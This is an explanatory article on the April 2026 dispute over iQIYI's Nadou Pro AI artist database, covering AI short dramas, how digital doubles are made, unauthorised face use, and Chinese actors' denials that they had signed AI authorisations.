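# The iQIYI AI artist database dispute: the April 2026 announcement, the actors' denials and what followed

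## iQIYI, AI drama and actors' faces before April 2026

The iQIYI artist database dispute concerns whether Chinese actors had agreed to let AI productions use their faces and voices. It began on 20 April 2026, when the Chinese streaming company iQIYI announced that more than 100 performers had joined a database for AI-made film and television. Within hours, the teams of several well-known actors said they had signed no such permission. Much of the anger came from events in the preceding six weeks, most of which had little to do with iQIYI.

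### The company

iQIYI is one of China's big subscription video services, roughly a Netflix that also sells advertising. According to iQIYI's *Form 20-F*, the annual report it files with American regulators, the service opened in April 2010 as qiyi.com, took its present name in 2011 and listed on Nasdaq in March 2018. The search company Baidu owns about 45% of the shares and, because its stock carries ten votes apiece, holds 89% of the voting power. Gong Yu founded iQIYI and still runs it as chief executive.

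iQIYI's business depends on long dramas, which are expensive. iQIYI (2026) reported revenue of 27.29 billion yuan (US$3.90 billion) for 2025, including 16.81 billion from membership fees (about 62%) and 5.19 billion from advertising. The company spent 15.45 billion yuan, or 57% of its revenue, on making or licensing content.

iQIYI's revenue fell 7% in 2025. Membership income fell 5%, which the company attributed to a lighter slate of shows. Operating income dropped from 1.81 billion yuan to 229 million, and a net profit of 764 million yuan in 2024 became a net loss of 206 million. The 81% fall in the title of Caixin Global's *iQiyi Profit Plunges 81% as Blockbuster Drought Weighs on Streaming Giant* (2026) matches adjusted profit, which leaves out items such as share-based pay and remained positive. Caixin attributes the decline to a shortage of hits. iQIYI had four of the ten most-watched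 new dramas of 2025 but none of the top three, and total views for the country's top 20 dramas fell by a fifth.

iQIYI faced competition from short dramas, which are series made mainly for phones, with episodes of a few minutes or less. An industry report put their average daily viewing at 129 minutes in December 2025, ahead of long-form video. Much of that viewing was on Hongguo, a short-drama app owned by ByteDance, which also owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Wallstreetcn's *Why iQIYI Finds Itself Under Pressure from All Sides* (2026) describes Hongguo's free episodes and fast plot twists as an attack on long video's core market. It also gives a financial motive for iQIYI's interest in AI: the company was preparing a Hong Kong listing while its American shares, at $1.40 on 20 April, had lost nearly half their value since September. iQIYI began adding short dramas of its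 own in 2024 and had about 20,000 by the end of 2025.

Gong's case for AI was about cost. In *爱奇艺CEO龚宇：AI长片今秋或现爆款*, a China Securities Journal interview published two days before the announcement, he told 杨 (2026) that a film routinely costs 60 or 70 million yuan to make, and sometimes several hundred million, yet can fail on its opening-day ticket sales. His rule of thumb was that if AI cuts the cost of a work to a tenth or a twentieth, the number of creators rises at least tenfold and the number of works at least a hundredfold. He based this on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. He said iQIYI would keep making a few headline productions and leave most of the space to outside creators, who would own their work. This was a forecast, and Gong had an AI tool to sell. No long AI film had yet become a hit,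 though he thought the first might arrive that autumn.

### The growth of AI drama

Short dramas were a natural place for AI video to start because viewers expect little of any single shot. They also had 718 million monthly users by February 2026, according to a figure from the analytics firm QuestMobile cited in *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026). One short-video professional told Cao that a year earlier, AI video had been choppy and visibly artificial, mostly still images or clips of a few seconds. The tools then improved quickly. In mid-February, ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 spread across social media through short clips with a cinematic look. The European Commission's *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026) describes the film industry's angry response.

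The most widely quoted measure of the boom comes from the research firm DataEye, which found that AI productions made up 38% of the top 100 "comic dramas" in January 2026, up from 7% a year before. English-language accounts differ on what DataEye was counting. Cao describes animated shorts. The Chinese wording in *不只是新技术赋能 AI短剧更是人文与科技的叠加Buff* (厉 and 江, 2026) refers to AI dramas that imitate real people. This is the reading that matters for actors, because it means the growth was in shows with lifelike human faces.

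Estimates of the savings vary. Cao estimates that costs fell from 50,000 yuan an episode to 5,000, and production time from 2–4 weeks to 3–7 days. A senior vice president of Kuaishou, the short-video company that sells the Kling video model, claimed smaller savings, with costs below a third of the old level and schedules more than 60% shorter. The actual savings probably depend on how much hand-correction a producer is willing to pay for.

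Output figures are even rougher. 新浪剧评社's *AI短剧抄袭有多严重* (2026) reports more than 14,000 new AI short dramas in January alone, about 470 a day. QuestMobile counted only a little over 3,200 new short dramas of all kinds during the Spring Festival holiday. The two firms almost certainly counted different things, so their figures give little more than an order of magnitude.

Producers have two reasons to pay for a famous face even when AI can generate new ones cheaply. The first is that the generated faces look alike. In 北京晚报's *AI短剧“千人一面”为哪般* (2026), a newspaper investigation, viewers said they had to tell characters apart by their clothes. The second is that a face with a fan base gives viewers a reason to stop scrolling, which they would need if Gong was right that the number of works would grow a hundredfold. Wallstreetcn makes this argument too, calling the images, voices and acting styles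 of known performers scarce goods in a flood of generated content.

Technical quality is a weaker reason. A real face helps the software, but any real face will do, and a star's face adds only recognition. Brokers quoted 北京晚报 about 200 yuan for a year's use of an ordinary person's face, and between 800 and 1,000 yuan per drama for a model's or a working actor's.

### Making a digital double

A digital double is a computer-generated version of a real performer that a producer can place in scenes the performer never filmed. A basic double can be made from a few photographs taken from different angles. For one that will appear in cinema close-ups, a visual-effects house seats the actor inside a ring of synchronised cameras and records a long series of expressions. Software then uses the images to reconstruct the head as a three-dimensional surface with skin texture. The voice is recorded separately.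 A crude clone needs only seconds of speech, but one that sounds convincing when the character shouts or cries needs far more. Producers can then use this material in several ways, and each method leaves different material behind.

The cheapest method is to give a video model **reference images**. If a producer types only a text description, the character's face shifts from frame to frame. DoNews' *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to choose one still picture as a "visual anchor", turn it into a sheet showing the character from the front, side and back, and supply that sheet each time the model generates a shot. This does not change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The producer keeps the photographs and the sheet, and the company operating the video model may hold copies of whatever the producer uploaded. Anyone who has the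 sheet can make new scenes with it.

The model can stop matching the reference when a character turns away, covers the face with a hand or moves through changing light, and it then fills the gap from its training. Producers call this identity drift. The team showed DoNews a clip in which the male lead looked like the actor Xiao Zhan for a few shots, even though the prompt and the reference sheet were both in order. ByteDance's own guide to Seedance 2.0 lists mid-video face changes as a typical fault and attributes them to mixed-up references and faces that are too small in the frame.

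**Fine-tuning** changes the model itself. The producer trains a general image or video model on pictures of one person, often a few dozen, each with a caption containing an invented name. Training adjusts the weights until the name reliably produces that face, including at angles no photograph covered. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing power, so a common shortcut is low-rank adaptation. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million.

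The result is a small file that contains the likeness, and anybody with the same base model can copy the file and load it. Deleting the original photographs does not affect the file. This is why the Beijing lawyer Xiao Sa told 北京晚报 that people who license their faces should look for a clause requiring the other side to delete all the face-modelling data when the contract ends.

A commercial model who works under the name Qihai had accused the makers of an AI costume drama, *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, of stealing her face. In June 2026, after the series had come down, she found faces very close to hers in advertisements for other AI dramas. She suspects that the series' makers trained an AI model on her whole portfolio, but somebody may instead have used her public photographs as references again. A private fine-tune would not put her face into a public model unless that model's operator had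 also trained on the pictures. She cannot tell from outside which happened.

The remaining route begins with **a filmed performance**. A camera records somebody acting, software tracks the head, gaze, lips and body frame by frame, and a generative model draws new frames that follow those movements with a chosen face, costume and setting. Gong seems to have had this in mind when he told Yang that leading productions might, for now, still need "performance transfer" from real people. A stand-in can supply the movement while a star supplies the face. The producer keeps the footage, the tracking data and whatever images defined the face, and can later use the tracking data to animate a different character or put the face on somebody else's performance.

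A producer may not need to collect photographs or scans of a very famous actor. DoNews reports that later in 2026, journalists at the news site The Paper entered the names of seven celebrities, including Yi Yangqianxi and Xiao Zhan, into four AI generators and asked for images of each person eating pasta. The Chinese tool Jimeng produced recognisable likenesses of the Chinese stars in most attempts. The other three tools had restrictions, but the restrictions had gaps. Withholding photographs and scans therefore offers these actors little protection, and permission is about the only thing they can still give or refuse.

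### The disputes of March and early April

Production companies started announcing AI performers in March 2026. Yaoke Media, which uses the English name Youhug, unveiled Qin Lingyue and Lin Xiyan, invented characters with their own social-media accounts and leading roles in an AI short drama. Yuxiao Media announced six AI actors built from real people. *AI角色進劇組，藝人授權分身* (林, 2026) describes how Yuxiao signed actors and influencers and obtained their likenesses, voices and biometric data under licence.

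The two invented characters caused the trouble. Yaoke attributed them to its algorithm team and a large body of data, which left open whose faces the data included. Many viewers thought Lin Xiyan looked like a collage of three actresses, Zhao Jinmai, Zhang Zifeng and Liang Jie, according to City News Service's *Actors Body Hits Out At Rampant AI Cloning of Voice, Image* (2026). Resemblance alone does not prove that Yaoke used anyone's pictures, since a model trained on many attractive faces tends to produce blends of them. Yaoke also promised to keep its AI actors out of live-action series, according to BriefGlance's *Youhug Media Unveils AI Actors, Betting on a Sci-Fi Future for Cinema* (2026). That offered little reassurance to actors in smaller roles. City News Service reported that some production companies were testing AI for every part except the leads, and that some actors said their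 portraits could be obtained for 500 yuan.

In late March two people who were not actors, a stylist of traditional Chinese dress and a model, also said that an AI drama, *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, had taken their faces for its characters. The character said to have the stylist's face was a villain, whom Jiemian's *After a flood of AI-generated dramas* describes as overweight and vulgar. In *‘Clearly me’: Chinese AI drama accused of stealing faces* (Xu and Romero, 2026), the model says she found her face on a cruel character and felt bewildered, then angry and afraid. The series had more than 41 million views by the time Hongguo took it down on 31 March, according to Sixth Tone. Hongguo said the producer had failed to show that it had proper permission for the faces, and barred the producer from uploading for 15 days.

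Hongguo removed 1,718 animated short dramas for breaking its rules in the first quarter of 2026. It suspected 670 of them of using people's facial information without consent.

On 2 April the performers' committee of the China Federation of Radio and Television Associations condemned face-swapping, voice cloning and the re-editing of existing footage. It rejected the usual excuses that a video was "non-commercial" or a fan's "secondary creation". The committee also objected to companies training AI models on actors' images and voices without permission, according to the summary in GMT8Press' *The China Television Artists Association issued a statement on AI face swapping* (2026).

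The most prominent case came three days later. Yi Yangqianxi, known abroad as Jackson Yee, is a singer and film actor who became famous as a teenager in the boy band TFBoys. Several AI-generated short dramas featuring his face were circulating online. Yi has a studio, which in Chinese entertainment is a company that manages one performer and speaks for him or her. *Jackson Yee Targets AI Content Makers in Growing Image Rights Battle* (Tonboriday, 2026) reports that the studio issued a statement in the early hours of Sunday 5 April, saying that Yi had not appeared in the productions and had authorised nobody to use his image for AI synthesis. *Outcry over AI images in drama series* (Cao, 2026) adds that the studio had hired lawyers.

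The evidence for some details of the case is weaker. OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Infringe on Celebrity Likeness, Prompt Legal Action* reports that the dramas copied his voice as well as his face and appeared on several platforms, some of which then removed them. But that text is an AI-written summary of news coverage, and Cao's report of the studio's statement mentions only his image. The evidence for Hongguo's involvement is stronger. 经视直播's *杨紫邓为易烊千玺都曾被AI换脸侵权* (2026) names Yi, Yang Zi and Deng Wei as actors whose faces AI dramas on that platform had used without permission.

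The studios of Zhang Jingyi and Deng Wei quickly followed, saying on 6 April that Hongguo dramas were using their clients' images without authorisation and that they had told lawyers to gather evidence. The next day Hongguo began a campaign against low-quality comic dramas, and within a week it had blocked or removed 3,522 of them. Since 1 April, regulators had also required producers to file AI comic dramas with the authorities before release.

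By mid-April, fake dramas featuring real stars were already circulating. A well-known actor's studio therefore had good reason to respond quickly to any suggestion that its client had agreed to AI work. Otherwise, viewers, and perhaps producers, might take the fakes for licensed work.

### Nadou Pro

iQIYI launched its own AI production platform in the middle of all this. Nadou Pro went into pre-commercial release on 30 March, the day before *Peach Blossom Hairpin* came down. iQIYI (2026) billed it as China's first AI agent built specifically for professional film and television, meaning software that carries out a chain of production tasks from instructions in ordinary language. It covered the work from script development and storyboards to finished footage, with separate agents for screenwriting, art direction, storyboarding and visual effects. The company had form in this area. By the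 end of 2025 its script-assessment tool had evaluated more than 17,000 scripts, according to a release carried by AAP, and it had also developed a set of agents that turned scripts into animation.

iQIYI argued that AI could easily produce clips of under 30 seconds, but that long stories at professional quality remained hard. It said Nadou Pro was meant to close that gap by building cinematic working methods into each step. Liu Wenfeng, a senior vice president, said it was for "AI creators and filmmakers" and that the aim was to make AI the most powerful creative engine in professional filmmaking.

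It combined iQIYI's own QiZhi models with outside ones, including ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling. iQIYI was therefore relying in part on technology from the short-video companies that were taking its viewers.

As evidence that the tool worked, iQIYI pointed to internal tests since late 2025 and to 16 forthcoming films from a programme it ran with the Oscar-winning cinematographer Peter Pau. Gong told 杨 that a few dozen people from outside the film industry had made the films, and that their lighting and texture could hardly be told from conventional footage with the naked eye. One production, *Celestial Quest*, a film with an apocalyptic, giant-robot look, had already premiered on iQIYI on 31 March, and its director credited Nadou Pro's tools for designing characters, scenes and storyboards. iQIYI chose these examples itself, but they show that it was advertising invented characters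 in invented worlds at this stage.

The launch release contains nothing about real actors' faces or voices, or about licensing them. The release that iQIYI (2026) published on 17 April, just after the Beijing International Film Festival made Nadou Pro its official production agent, doesn't either. The list of performers came three days later, with the commercial version.

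## What iQIYI announced on 20 April 2026

At its annual conference in Beijing, iQIYI announced that more than 100 performers had "joined" an artist database inside Nadou Pro. Reports soon changed this to "signed", and some described the performers as signing over their faces and voices. These stronger versions came mostly from people outside iQIYI, although the company did little to rule them out.

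Actors' likenesses were a small part of the iQIYI World Conference, held on 20 and 21 April. According to iQIYI's (2026) English press release, the company presented more than 350 new titles and opened Nadou Pro for commercial use. Gong also said iQIYI would become a "non-centralized social media-alike platform". Zhang (2026) explains in *iQiyi Overhauls Content Strategy With AI-Driven Creator Ecosystem*, an article for the financial news service Yicai, that outside creators would decide what to make, pay for it themselves, upload it and compete for viewers. The artist database would help those creators find casts.

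### Who made the claim

Reports disagree about who said that more than 100 actors had joined the database. Yicai's Zhang credits Gong. Jiang (2026), in *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate*, also credits Gong, but says the actors had "agreed to join". City News Service's *iQIYI's AI Actor Database Sparks Debate as Over 100 Artists Sign Up* and China Daily's *iQIYI charts AI-powered future at World Conference 2026* (2026) credit Liu Wenfeng, the senior vice president. AFP's *Outrage in China after streaming site debuts AI actor 'database'* (2026) attributes the figure to "a senior executive", which fits Liu better than Gong, the founder.

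Liu is the more likely of the two. 新浪网's *爱奇艺官宣100多名艺人签约AI艺人库* (2026), a newspaper item reposted on the portal Sina, reports that Gong talked about technology and the industry, then iQIYI presented the database, and an unnamed "presenter" listed some of the people in it. A writer who had just named Gong, the chief executive, would be unlikely to call him "the presenter" in the next sentence.

Wallstreetcn, citing a reporter in the hall, quotes Gong as saying that the list showed only a performer's willingness to authorise AI work, and that an actor who agreed to one project and one role had not agreed to any other. iQIYI gave much the same explanation after actors began denying that they had signed anything. If Gong had not already said this at the conference, the company was backing away from its original claim rather than repeating it. Wallstreetcn published its account on 21 April, when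 the row was a day old, and neither Zhang nor China Daily mentions the remark in reporting the conference. The quotation is long and specific enough to be believable, but a second witness would make it more reliable.

### Joined, signed or authorised

The Chinese verb in most accounts is 入驻 (*ruzhu*), literally "to move in". Chinese internet companies use it for a shop that opens on an online marketplace or a newspaper that joins a social network. It implies that the newcomer has agreed to something, but not what. A shop that "moves in" has normally accepted a contract with the platform, so a reader could easily assume that the actors had too.

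The meaning shifted within a single item on 新浪网 (Sina). The body text says performers were "moving in" (入驻) and had "joined" (已加入), while the headline says they were "signing a contract" (签约). Another Sina repost, which lists the newspaper Xiaoxiang Morning News among its sources, combines the two terms as 签约入驻, "signed and moved in".

A third Sina repost makes a much stronger claim, that Gong announced 117 performers had "cooperated deeply" and signed AI authorisation agreements (签署了AI授权协议), which allowed the platform to scan their expressions, movements and voices. The repost gives no source for this, and the claim contradicts Wallstreetcn's report from the hall. The repost is dated 24 June but says iQIYI had not yet responded to the denials, so the text presumably dates from 20 April.

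RADII's *Will an AI Actor Database Reshape China's Film Industry?* quotes the announcement as "more than 100 artists in deep collaborative partnerships have agreed to join". This most naturally refers to performers who already worked closely with iQIYI. It may explain the "deep cooperation" in the Sina text, which presents that existing relationship as an AI deal.

English-language outlets made similar changes. City News Service wrote that the performers had "signed agreements to join". Tonboriday's *iQIYI Faces Backlash After Claiming 100 Stars Joined AI Actor Project* (2026), a post on an entertainment blog, said they had reportedly signed agreements letting iQIYI use their faces, voices and performance data. Layar Hijau's *iQIYI is developing AI actors using the voices and likenesses* (2026), citing reports circulating online, described a system that would use collected data and motion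 capture to produce digital actors.

iQIYI does not appear to have said that it had licensed anyone's facial data. Its English release mentions neither the 100 performers nor any scans, and offers creators only the chance to "collaborate with affiliated talent". Liu told AFP on the day, "We are not currently licensing the likeness of actors."

The closest thing to a contrary statement is in *iQIYI's AI artist library faces growing storm as actors deny authorization* (Wu, 2026), a report for the technology site TechNode. Wu reports that the company said the programme "will use authorized multimodal data" (presumably pictures, sound and movement) to build digital avatars of performers. The quoted words are Wu's paraphrase, and they describe a plan. But if the paraphrase is accurate, iQIYI was presenting the database as a route to licensed digital doubles, and viewers who thought it already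 contained licensed faces had some basis for the idea but were premature.

| What the performers had done | Chinese wording | Where it appears | Whose wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 入驻; 已加入 | China Daily; AFP; body of 新浪网's item | iQIYI's, probably from Liu |
| Agreed to join | | RADII, in quotation marks; Jiang | Probably iQIYI's |
| Expressed willingness to authorise AI work | | Wallstreetcn | Gong's |
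| Signed | 签约 | Headline of 新浪网's item; City News Service | Reporters' |
| Signed agreements covering face and voice | 签署了AI授权协议 | Sina repost of 24 June; Tonboriday | Unsourced |

### The names

City News Service reports six names from Liu's announcement: the actors Ma Su, Cheng Taishen, Chen Zheyuan and Zeng Shunxi, the talk-show comedian Fang Zhuren and the comic actor Jiang Long. Wallstreetcn also reports that Ma and Chen were on the list iQIYI displayed. AFP photographed the database on a television screen at the event.

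新浪网's item, which credits the newspaper Jiangnan Metropolis Daily, cites a video from the hall in which the presenter reportedly named nine performers. They include Yu Hewei, Zhang Ruoyun and Wang Churan, whose teams all denied authorising AI work. If the presenter did name these three, iQIYI itself started the confusion, and their teams' denials would be hard to reconcile with its later assurance that nobody had entered the database without consent.

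The item does not include the video, and a second description of the footage differs. 新浪网's *爱奇艺疯了引爆热搜！张若昀、王楚然、于和伟等演员集体发声* (2026) lists Ma Su, Chen Zheyuan, Zeng Shunxi, Cheng Lei, Fang Zhuren and Jiang Long, in the same order as the first description but without Yu, Zhang Ruoyun and Wang. This list cannot be treated as independent evidence, because the same Sina account posted both texts. The shorter list appears with iQIYI's reply to the controversy, so an editor may have cut the three names after the company disowned them.

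City News Service is better evidence. Its list of the people Liu named omits the three, and it reports that a check found that none of them had joined. It adds that some performers reportedly issued denials because unverified online lists had named them. GMT8 Press' *iQIYI* (2026) reports that some media outlets published corrections about the three in the early hours of 21 April, and that iQIYI then reposted these corrections. Most likely, the names came from one of those lists and a reporter attached them to the video. This is an inference, and the recording could disprove it.

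The total is better supported. Zhang reports that Yicai counted 117 performers listed on the platform as of publication on 21 April, and RADII reproduces an image from the social network RedNote that it describes as showing all 117. So "more than 100" was accurate for the number of people listed. The count doesn't establish what each of them had agreed to, or whether the list was the same the day before. The June text on Sina may have taken the figure from the platform and attributed it to Gong.

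### From search to contract

Liu described the database as a casting directory. As City News Service reports it, a creator would choose a listed performer who suited the part, then contact that performer's team through iQIYI's platform to discuss terms and how to carry out the work. Wu adds that format, scope and pay would be negotiable case by case. Liu told AFP that the actor would have to confirm everything, down to "which shot".

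Gong's description was similar. He told an interviewer that Nadou Pro would in principle extend the existing relationship between talent agencies and productions to AI work, as theHive.Asia's *iQiyi responds to Nadou Pro backlash over its AI artist database* (2026) reports. The actor would still decide on roles.

A directory of this kind needs names, photographs and agents' contact details, but no face scans, so Liu's statement that iQIYI was "not currently" licensing likenesses is compatible with having 117 people on the list. After an actor and a creator agree, somebody has the harder job of making the digital double, storing the files and deciding what the creator receives. A creator who gets finished shots has much less control over an actor's likeness than one who gets a reference sheet or a fine-tuned model. Neither the English release nor Liu's published remarks specify which of these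 iQIYI intended to provide.

The database was a small part of Nadou Pro. According to the release, the product already integrated nearly 70 AI agents, but Cheng writes in *AI can decentralize film and TV production for the better* that iQIYI had "launched or planned" that many. A creator can work alone, with agents doing the jobs of a crew, in what China Daily calls a "one person company" mode, or share the workflow with other people.

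Alongside the agents, iQIYI offers a rights library of existing stories that creators can license for adaptation, and a stock of digital sets, props and virtual characters. By August, the library held more than 6,500 titles, and creators could choose from over 800 digital assets and 150 synthetic voices, according to 中华网's *爱奇艺举办创作者大会，打出扶持“组合拳”共建多赢的创作者生态* (2026). A creator who didn't want to negotiate with an actor's agent could therefore cast an invented character and give it a stock voice.

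The finished work is released on iQIYI, and the creator's earnings depend on how it performs, with no upper limit. Until the end of 2026, iQIYI was adding a 20% subsidy for AI-generated series and for mid-length series, which have episodes of at least five minutes and run for at least an hour in total. Gong told the business outlet 36Kr, in the interview that Cheng's article translates, that iQIYI might also invest adaptation rights and computing power in a project. The release does not cover what performers would earn. According to iQIYI's description, the creator and the actor's team would have to agree on the actor's pay themselves, which might be a flat fee or a share of the revenue.

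### The hundredfold argument

Gong made the same case for this that he had made to the China Securities Journal two days earlier. Cheng reports that he calls it the "one-one-two" law because, he says, costs fall tenfold, the number of creators rises tenfold and the number of works rises a hundredfold. On stage he again cited the Jevons paradox and its original example, in which James Watt's steam engine burned coal more efficiently and Britain ended up burning more of it.

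Some evidence supports the fall in costs. In a June speech reproduced in 中华网's *爱奇艺龚宇在北京网络视听艺术大会演讲* (2026), Gong put the saving at 90% for shots of fires, explosions and falls, compared with filming them or using conventional effects. He also cited *Hell Grind*, an AI feature shown at Cannes, which cost less than US$500,000, under a seventeenth of the 60 million yuan he had given as the low end for an ordinary film. But Gong chose these examples, and one would expect AI to save the most on fires and explosions, since simple dialogue scenes are already fairly cheap to film.

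A hundredfold rise in output is also believable. Once phones made filming nearly free, the number of videos grew by far more than that. It is less clear that anybody would earn a living from the extra works. If a work costs a tenth as much and there are a hundred times as many, total spending on production rises tenfold. Revenue would also have to rise tenfold for the average work to recover the same share of its cost as it does now. If revenue only doubled, the average work would recover a fifth of that share.

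Coal is a poor comparison for judging whether revenue could grow that much, because factories could always find another use for cheap steam power, while viewers have only so many hours in the day. Gong acknowledged to 36Kr that user attention is limited and that people who watch short dramas may not have the energy for long ones. In the June speech, he argued that more varied works would bring out demand the industry had not met, and that the market would then expand "steadily". Steady expansion is a reasonable hope, but it is a long way from tenfold growth. Under iQIYI's new model, creators would bear much of the loss on works they had paid for and nobody watched.

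Early figures from the platform can't settle the question. iQIYI (2026) claimed more than 10,000 active creators for Nadou Pro in late May, and Gong claimed more than 20,000 in June. Both said it had supported "over 100" productions. That is quick growth in users, but there is no earlier output figure to compare with, and a supported production may be unfinished or unwatched.

Gong also applied the argument to actors. 新浪网's item on the "signing" quotes him as saying that AI could take an actor from four dramas a year to fourteen and leave more time for rest. In Wallstreetcn's longer and quite different version, Gong describes actors working thirteen or fourteen hours a day for months at Hengdian, a studio complex in Zhejiang province, with no life of their own. With AI, they could accept less money for each job and go from two projects a year to four. He advised against fourteen because it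 "would saturate the market". Wallstreetcn's version is probably closer to what he said, since it gives a reason for rejecting the number that every other report has him recommending.

If all 117 listed performers took four AI projects a year, as Gong recommended, they could fill 468 roles annually. One count put new AI short dramas in January at about 470 a day. Nearly all AI productions would therefore still have to use invented faces, unknown people's faces or stolen ones.

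### "Intangible cultural heritage"

Gong's remark about live action angered people most. In RADII's version, the fullest in English, he suggested that "real human live action work will become increasingly rare" and might one day become an intangible cultural heritage. Tonboriday places the remark next to a statement that AI in film and television is unstoppable. The Chinese state officially uses the term "intangible cultural heritage" for traditions such as Peking opera, and AFP explains that in Chinese it suggests a relic worth preserving. The label is respectful, but people generally apply it to things that can no longer support themselves through ticket sales alone.

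AFP words the prediction differently, saying that "fully human-made work" might become heritage. A series shot with real actors but with AI-painted backgrounds is still live action, but it is no longer fully human-made. If AFP's wording is right, Gong was predicting that almost every production would use some AI, which few people in the industry would dispute. RADII's wording means he was predicting that productions would mostly stop filming actors.

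Gong made a milder prediction to 36Kr at the same conference. He called numerical forecasts risky but thought that after five years perhaps half of the top film and television works online would be live action and half AI-made. This is compatible with live action becoming "increasingly rare". If the number of live-action productions stayed the same while total output grew a hundredfold, live action would shrink to 1% of all works but could still supply half of the top ones. His forecast would also fit a future in which only a few expensive live-action productions survived. Gong did not say how many live-action productions he expected to remain, which is what would matter most to actors looking for work.

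## Which actors denied signing, and what exactly they denied

On 20 April, representatives of Zhang Ruoyun, Yu Hewei, Wang Churan and Li Yitong denied that the actors had signed any permission for AI work. Some reports add a fifth actor, Chen Zheyuan. The denials were narrower than most coverage implied. None of the four is on record as refusing future AI work, and at least three of them do not seem to have been in iQIYI's database.

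### Monday and Tuesday

No report gives an exact time for any of the statements, but their rough order is clear. Gong made his remarks about actors' workloads on the morning of Monday 20 April, according to a Jiangnan Metropolis Daily item on 新浪网. AFP reported that by midday "iQIYI went nuts" was the most-discussed phrase on Weibo, China's main microblogging site.

Zhang Ruoyun's studio posted its denial shortly after the announcement, and people connected with Wang, Li and Yu followed, according to Wu. Jiang reports that several denials had appeared "by Monday afternoon". iQIYI issued its first written statement that afternoon, and Gong gave an interview to the business news organisation CBN.

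In the early hours of Tuesday, media outlets then published corrections about Yu, Zhang and Wang, and iQIYI reposted them. The whole exchange took less than a day.

Sources disagree on whether the denials caused the anger or responded to it. GMT8 Press' *"IQIYI goes crazy" rises to the top of the hot search* (2026) reports that the phrase was trending before the denials, with users already asking whether the actors had given permission. A commentary reposted on Sina says the denials pushed the phrase to the top. AFP was reporting on the day, and its midday timing fits GMT8 Press' order better. If that order is right, the studios were replying to fans who were already upset.

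Some Chinese pages carry misleading dates because one Sina account, 每日新闻摘录 ("Daily News Digest"), reposted several of the April reports in June and July. The reposts describe events of 20 April, not new denials made over the summer.

### The statements

The newspaper Tonight News quoted three of the statements word for word, and a Sina repost preserves them. Yu's and Chen's statements are available only in paraphrase.

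| Performer | Who spoke | Wording, in translation | Legal action mentioned? | Had iQIYI named the performer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ruoyun | His studio | "Have not signed any AI-related authorisation. Legal is urgently handling it." | Lawyers, but no lawsuit | Probably not |
| Yu Hewei | His studio | Paraphrase: has signed no AI-related authorisation | None reported | Probably not |
| Wang Churan | An account run by her global fan club | "Have not signed any AI-related authorisation." | No | Probably not |
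| Li Yitong | A liaison account, 桐话小广播 | "Confirmed with the team: have not signed any film or television AI authorisation." | No | One weak report says so |
| Chen Zheyuan | His team, according to two weak reports | Paraphrase: has given no AI authorisation | None reported | Yes |

The studios were better placed than the liaison account or the fan club to know whether an actor had signed. A studio handles its actor's contracts, so Zhang's and Yu's studios could check their own files. Li's liaison account, which passes news from her team to her fans, had to ask, and told readers that it had. Wang's fan club gave no source for its answer, so on its own her denial is the weakest of those quoted. City News Service does not make this distinction, reporting that Yu, Zhang and Wang all spoke "through their teams". However, the overnight corrections also covered Wang, which supports the fan club's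 statement.

Only Zhang's studio mentioned lawyers. It wrote only that its 法务, a term for a legal department or its work, was "handling" the matter, which could mean anything from a phone call to a lawsuit. Wu's article reports this as "legal action was underway", although a caption in the same article has the more accurate "legal team is handling it urgently". The quoted words also don't identify an opponent. iQIYI is the obvious candidate, but if Zhang was never on its list, his lawyers may have been more concerned with whoever had put his name on a different list.

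Zhang and Wang both denied giving any AI authorisation to anyone. A Sina repost from June keeps that breadth for Zhang but narrows Wang's denial to agreements with iQIYI. The difference matters because fake AI dramas were already circulating, and viewers could tell from Wang's broader denial that any AI drama using her face was unlicensed, whoever had made it.

Li's statement covers only film and television, so taken literally, it doesn't rule out a deal on advertisements or games. But it was probably just a reply to the question fans were asking.

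Zhang's global fan club went further than his studio, issuing its own statement the same day that opposed the use of AI to imitate his image and voice, according to theHive.Asia's *Zhang Ruoyun denies signing his likeness to AI database* (2026). The fan club's statement doesn't commit Zhang to turning down an AI role.

### Three different denials

Reporters often used three similar claims interchangeably: that an actor "has signed no AI authorisation", "is not in the database" or "will not take part". One of these can easily be true when another is false.

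An actor could be in iQIYI's database and still truthfully deny having signed an AI authorisation, if his agent had told iQIYI he would consider AI roles and iQIYI listed him on that basis. Another actor could have signed an AI authorisation without being in the database, if she had licensed her face to a games company and never dealt with iQIYI. We still wouldn't know whether either of them would accept an AI film next month.

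All four well-supported statements fall under "has signed no AI authorisation", including Yu's, which Zhang Yushuo of Yicai describes as "similar" to the one from Zhang Ruoyun's studio.

The claim that an actor "is not in the database" came mainly from people other than the actors. Gong made it about some of the actors on Monday afternoon, and it appeared in the overnight corrections about Yu, Zhang and Wang. theHive.Asia reports that Wang and Yu "denied joining the database", and Wu reports that Zhang's studio denied "any involvement", but the quoted Chinese statements from Zhang's and Wang's sides don't mention the database.

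City News Service doesn't explain who checked that the three were absent, or how. The corrections also came after the denials, so they don't by themselves rule out that iQIYI removed a name in between. A readable photograph of Monday's display would show whether any of the three had been listed.

One detail in the Jiangnan Metropolis Daily text slightly favours iQIYI. The text lists Zhang Ruoyun among the performers the presenter named, but then explains that his name "had also been mentioned in reports", which would be odd to add if the presenter had just read his name out.

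Li's case is harder to settle because the overnight corrections did not cover her. According to the June repost, she was shown on the big screen along with Zhang, Wang, Yu and Chen, but the repost is poor evidence because it also contains the unsupported claim about 117 signed agreements. The other published lists from the event leave her out, though they give only six to nine of the 117 names. It is therefore unclear whether she was in the database, but the truth of her statement does not depend on that.

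Only AFP reported actors saying anything like "will not take part". It wrote that a number of actors had declared they "had not or would not" sign up, and gave no names. Some actors may well have refused outright, but AFP's sentence doesn't show that Zhang, Yu, Wang or Li did.

The wording of the denials makes more sense as a reply to what people thought iQIYI had announced. Tonight News wrote that the company had "obtained AI authorisation" from about a hundred performers. "We have signed no AI authorisation" fully answers that claim, but not the weaker one that some performers had joined a casting directory.

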